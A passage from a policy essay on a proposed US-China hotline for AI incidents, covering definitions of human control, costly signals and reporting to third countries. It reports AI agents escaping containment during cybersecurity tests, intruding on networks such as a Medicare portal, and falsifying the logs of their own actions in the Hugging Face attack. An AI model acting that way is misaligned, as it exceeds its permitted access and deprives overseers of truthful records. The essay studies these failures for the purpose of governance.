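The American definition of "meaningful human control" requires an informed decision, so a commander who approved every strike within half a second could meet the Chinese definition but not the American one. An American operator who studied the situation and then launched a weapon that found its own target might meet only the American definition. The Chinese scholars add that the phrase is not an official military term in China.

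Each side has also suspected the other of choosing definitions to gain an advantage. Retired Chinese military leaders saw the Pentagon's principles for "responsible AI" as a bad-faith way to avoid negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to CNAS (2022). American observers doubted that China was serious about those negotiations, because it defined the weapons it wanted to ban so narrowly.

### A short list of triggers

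A warning line may not need shared definitions. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow listed events that an officer could recognise, such as unidentified objects on a warning system. It did not define aggression or strategic stability, on which the two governments would never have agreed. In 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, although they had not agreed on a definition of human control.

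The two governments seem to be heading the same way. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, Bessent said in September that they wanted to draw up a list of dangerous scenarios, with uncontrolled agents, cyberattacks and AI use by non-state groups under discussion. Such a list would avoid most of the disagreements in the glossaries. For example, an official required to report that an agent entered a foreign bank would not have to decide whether anybody had lost control of it.

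Even with a short list of triggers, the two governments could disagree about whether an incident qualifies. Suppose one trigger covers an AI agent that enters a bank "without human direction", and an engineer in California tells an agent to look for weaknesses in banking software. The agent picks a bank in Shanghai. American officials could argue that a person directed the agent, because the engineer gave it the goal. Chinese officials could argue that nobody did, because she didn't choose the target.

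The governments could drop the phrase "without human direction" and require a message whenever any AI agent enters a protected network. But intelligence services can use agents to spy, and no government will announce its own spying. The phrase exempts those operations, which the victim fears most.

An annex of worked cases, including the engineer's, would settle more of these disputes than another definition. For serious events, the governments could also agree on what to measure. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades loss of control by severity and persistence, from deviation to strict loss of control. Officials who disagree about the label can still report how long an agent ran and what it damaged.

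Waiting for researchers to agree on what "loss of control" means first would take too long. Mueller and Snell (2026) find that even people who write at length about loss of control often fail to establish what control is. They propose defining control in terms of setting and achieving goals, which is closer to the Chinese definition than to the American one.

The lack of shared definitions is a reason to keep the list of triggers short, but not to postpone the line. It would become a serious obstacle if the governments wrote "loss of control" or "serious incident" into the text and left each side to interpret those terms.

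### "It was our AI, not us"

If one government used the line to say that nobody had ordered an intrusion, the other might not believe it, because an attacker would say the same. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote in November that if AI agents accessed sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

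Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send, does not bind the sender and cannot be checked. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative when the sender and the receiver want partly the same outcome. After a victim discovers an intrusion, however, an innocent government and a guilty one both want to avoid retaliation, so both will deny having ordered it and the victim learns nothing from the denial.

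Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what would make the message worth reading:

odds of an accident after the message = odds before it × (chance that an innocent government would send it ÷ chance that a guilty one would)

If a guilty government and an innocent one would both certainly send a bare denial, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. To change the odds, the message must contain something that a guilty government would be much less likely to provide, known as a *costly signal*. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to send one. A state can *sink costs* by giving up something valuable at once, or *tie its hands* by exposing itself to a penalty later if its words prove false.

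Handing over a list of the addresses and passwords that the agent used is evidence of a government's innocence. The victim can use the list to close the way in, so an attacker would lose its access, while an innocent government would lose little. The evidence is strongest if the message arrives before the victim has noticed the intrusion, since a successful intruder has no reason to reveal it. It is still not conclusive, because an attacker might give up one entry point to protect another.

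A government that publicly names the company and denies any official role will lose credibility with its allies and legislature if a leaked document later shows that an intelligence agency gave the order. The government could also open the company's records to a court or regulator, but companies that expect prosecution may report incidents more slowly.

Some claims are easy to make and easy to check. In 1967 Johnson told Kosygin that the Soviets knew where the American carriers were, and Soviet ships confirmed it. In an AI incident, the sender can state when its engineers stopped the agent, and the victim can look for any activity after that time.

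The most detailed evidence would be the full record of what the agent did, but the agent itself may have falsified that record, a weakness that older kinds of evidence lacked. Robert Trager, an Oxford scholar of AI governance, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026 that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack found ways to falsify the records of their actions. A government could pass on such a record in good faith and mislead its rival.

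Developers could make tampering harder by continuously copying their logs to a system that the agents cannot reach. They could also deposit a *hash* of each log, a short code calculated from the file, with an outside body every few minutes. If anyone later changed a line, the file would no longer match its code. A match would show that nobody had altered the log since the deposit, but not that the log was accurate when the software wrote it.

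Good evidence can make a claim of accident more credible. In a hypothetical example, officials in Beijing might think there is an 80% chance that an intrusion by an American AI agent is an accident on an ordinary day, but only a 10% chance during a confrontation over Taiwan. A bare denial would change neither figure. If the message contained evidence that nine out of ten innocent governments would supply but only one in ten attackers would, the odds of an accident would become nine times higher, raising 80% to 97% and 10% to 50%.

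A message that would convince its receiver in a quiet week would leave real doubt in a crisis. That doubt is still useful, because a leader who thinks an accident is as likely as an attack has more reason to wait than one who is 90% sure of an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS told The Straits Times that a notification mechanism does not require strategic trust, only that both countries acknowledge they are vulnerable. He is right, as long as the messages contain facts that the receiver can check.

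A true denial might not end the dispute over responsibility. The Chinese glossary suggests applying two tests from international law to AI systems by analogy. Under *effective control*, a state is responsible for an act only if it gave direct orders for it. Under *overall control*, it is responsible if it financed, trained or equipped a group and also helped to organise or plan the group's military actions. If it is true that "No person told the agent to enter", the state would not be responsible under the first test. It might still be responsible under the second if its army had built the agent and planned the operation in which it went astray. The message can state who gave which order, but later talks would have to settle whether the state must pay for the damage.

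### What a warning gives away

A warning can expose a model's capabilities, by showing what it broke into, and weaknesses in the developer's safeguards. If the sender names a flaw in the rival's software, the rival will fix it, and the sender's spies can no longer use it.

Much of this information about American companies is already becoming public. CNAS reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. If a company will publish the facts within weeks, Washington gives up little by sending Beijing a few of them on the first night.

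Chinese companies have disclosed less. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", which they are already struggling to build abroad (Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026). In October a group of investigators with roots in California reported that agents linked to Tencent were seeking information from a map application. Tencent's AI division acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior". It said that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models and that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting. The public learned of the case from outsiders, and a rival government would want to check Tencent's explanation even if it is true.

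The United States might therefore send more warnings than it receives, at least at first. This would be more irritating than dangerous, since warning Beijing also protects the United States from retaliation for something it did not order. Washington would have a stronger reason to stop if, after a year of sending warnings, it found Chinese agents in its networks that Beijing had known about.

Export controls could also hinder the sharing of technical records. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that China's commerce and science ministries have proposed controls on 23 more AI-related technologies, partly because the technology could escape control. The proposal suggests that Beijing takes runaway AI seriously, but depending on the final rules, it might also require a Chinese official to get permission before sending a detailed agent log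 to Washington. The two governments would do well to exempt incident reports from their export controls in advance.

Governments may also have too little to disclose. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers carry states' reports about their own acts. With frontier AI, private companies hold the facts, and Washington mostly lets them decide whether to report. She is right that a line without reporting duties would carry only what companies chose to tell. But her claim that a line on the nuclear model is "pointless" without regulation of the companies goes too far, because developers have reported several incidents voluntarily, and a government could have passed those reports on.

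The line is likely to carry mostly reports of commercial agents that have already reached the rival's network, because governments will probably keep military accidents and any escapes the rival hasn't noticed secret, whatever agreements they sign.

### Exchanges faster than any message

Two automated systems could attack and counterattack many times before a duty officer had read the first sentence of a warning. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. A message on the line might then get lost among hundreds of other alerts.

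The best-documented attack by AI agents, on Hugging Face, was much slower than this, averaging one action every 25 seconds over five days. A warning on the first day could have shortened it considerably, but, as in the Medicare case, the developer had not yet noticed what its agents were doing.

Nobody has publicly documented a spiral between two countries' automated defences. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war are still lacking, and urged governments to do this "homework" before they suffer terrible consequences. The danger is a reasonable inference from how fast these systems act, but its size is unknown.

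A line could still help after a fast exchange between machines has ended. The exchange might damage networks on both sides within seconds, but people would then decide over the following hours whether to treat the damage as an act of war. An explanation that arrived after 30 minutes would be too late to protect the networks but might still inform that decision.

This defence fails if leaders have only minutes. In 1979, a warning system falsely reported a missile launch off Oregon, and a White House aide thought he had four or five minutes before impact. The Pentagon needed about that long to send a short message. An intrusion into a nuclear command network could create similar pressure, and Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with very severe effects.

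For such targets, governments need restraints that work without any message, like the rule that only a person may start a cyberattack on nuclear command systems. According to the South China Morning Post, Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, has suggested that the United States and China discuss a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define. A line could support such rules by letting one side ask whether a breach was an accident, but it could not replace them.

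### What Australia and France would hear

The US-China line would connect only two of the UN's 193 member states. If an American AI agent entered the systems of a Chinese bank and an Australian ministry on the same night, the United States might tell China, its rival, within the hour and Australia, its ally, only later by email.

The main argument for starting with two countries is that American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest models, and the publicly known escapes all involve their agents. If each government required its companies to report incidents so that it could share them over the line, it would also have the information to warn other countries. An essay published by Tsinghua CISS argues for putting AI safety on the agenda of US-China meetings because instability in one country "can quickly spill across the international system". The same reasoning supports warning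 third countries, but the September texts do not mention them.

A group of states, such as the signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish call, could exchange warnings among its members, but neither the United States nor China was among the first to sign that call. Both countries also refused to sign a February 2026 declaration on the responsible use of AI by armed forces, which 35 states signed at a summit in Spain, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026). A group without them would rarely hear from the government of the country where an AI system's developer is based.

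A UN mechanism could in principle include everyone, as the early notification convention for nuclear accidents already does in its field. But governments have more reason to leave things out of a message when more governments will read it. Suppose each government that receives a confidential warning has a 1% chance of leaking it. The risk of a leak is then 1% with one recipient, 19% with the other 21 members of a 22-country club, and 85% with the other 192 members of the UN. The true rate is unknown, but any official drafting a message for 192 governments will assume that the press will read it.

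Nobody has yet used any of these arrangements for an AI incident, so the comparison rests on how similar systems have worked.

| Arrangement | Speed | Candour | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China line | Minutes, once officials know the facts and have permission to write | One reader, but it is the main rival | Two governments, which host the leading developers |
| Club of states | Minutes to hours through named contacts | Highest among close allies; lower as the club grows | Members only; current groups lack the United States and China |
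| UN mechanism | Possibly the same day, as when Japan reported the Fukushima accident | Lowest; suits basic facts | Up to 193 states, though a state can keep silent |

The three arrangements could carry different parts of the same report. The US-China line needs addresses and times within minutes, but a UN contact point needs only the basic facts and could receive them after engineers have fixed the vulnerability. An ally could get the technical details through existing intelligence or cybersecurity links.

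The simplest improvement would be for Washington and Beijing to promise to warn any third country whose networks an agent from their territory has entered. They could do this without a new treaty or institution, through the UN's directory of cyber contacts or, on the American side, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. Under such a promise, OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal would have gone from one government to another instead of to a public mailbox, provided Washington knew about the intrusion.

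Common standards could come later, from a different body. Trager sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, and proposes a new international organisation to set AI standards, modelled on the boards that govern global finance. That organisation could write one reporting form for all three arrangements. The United States might object to imposed standards, but would find a voluntary form easier to accept. States outside the US-China line could use the form among themselves without waiting for either power.
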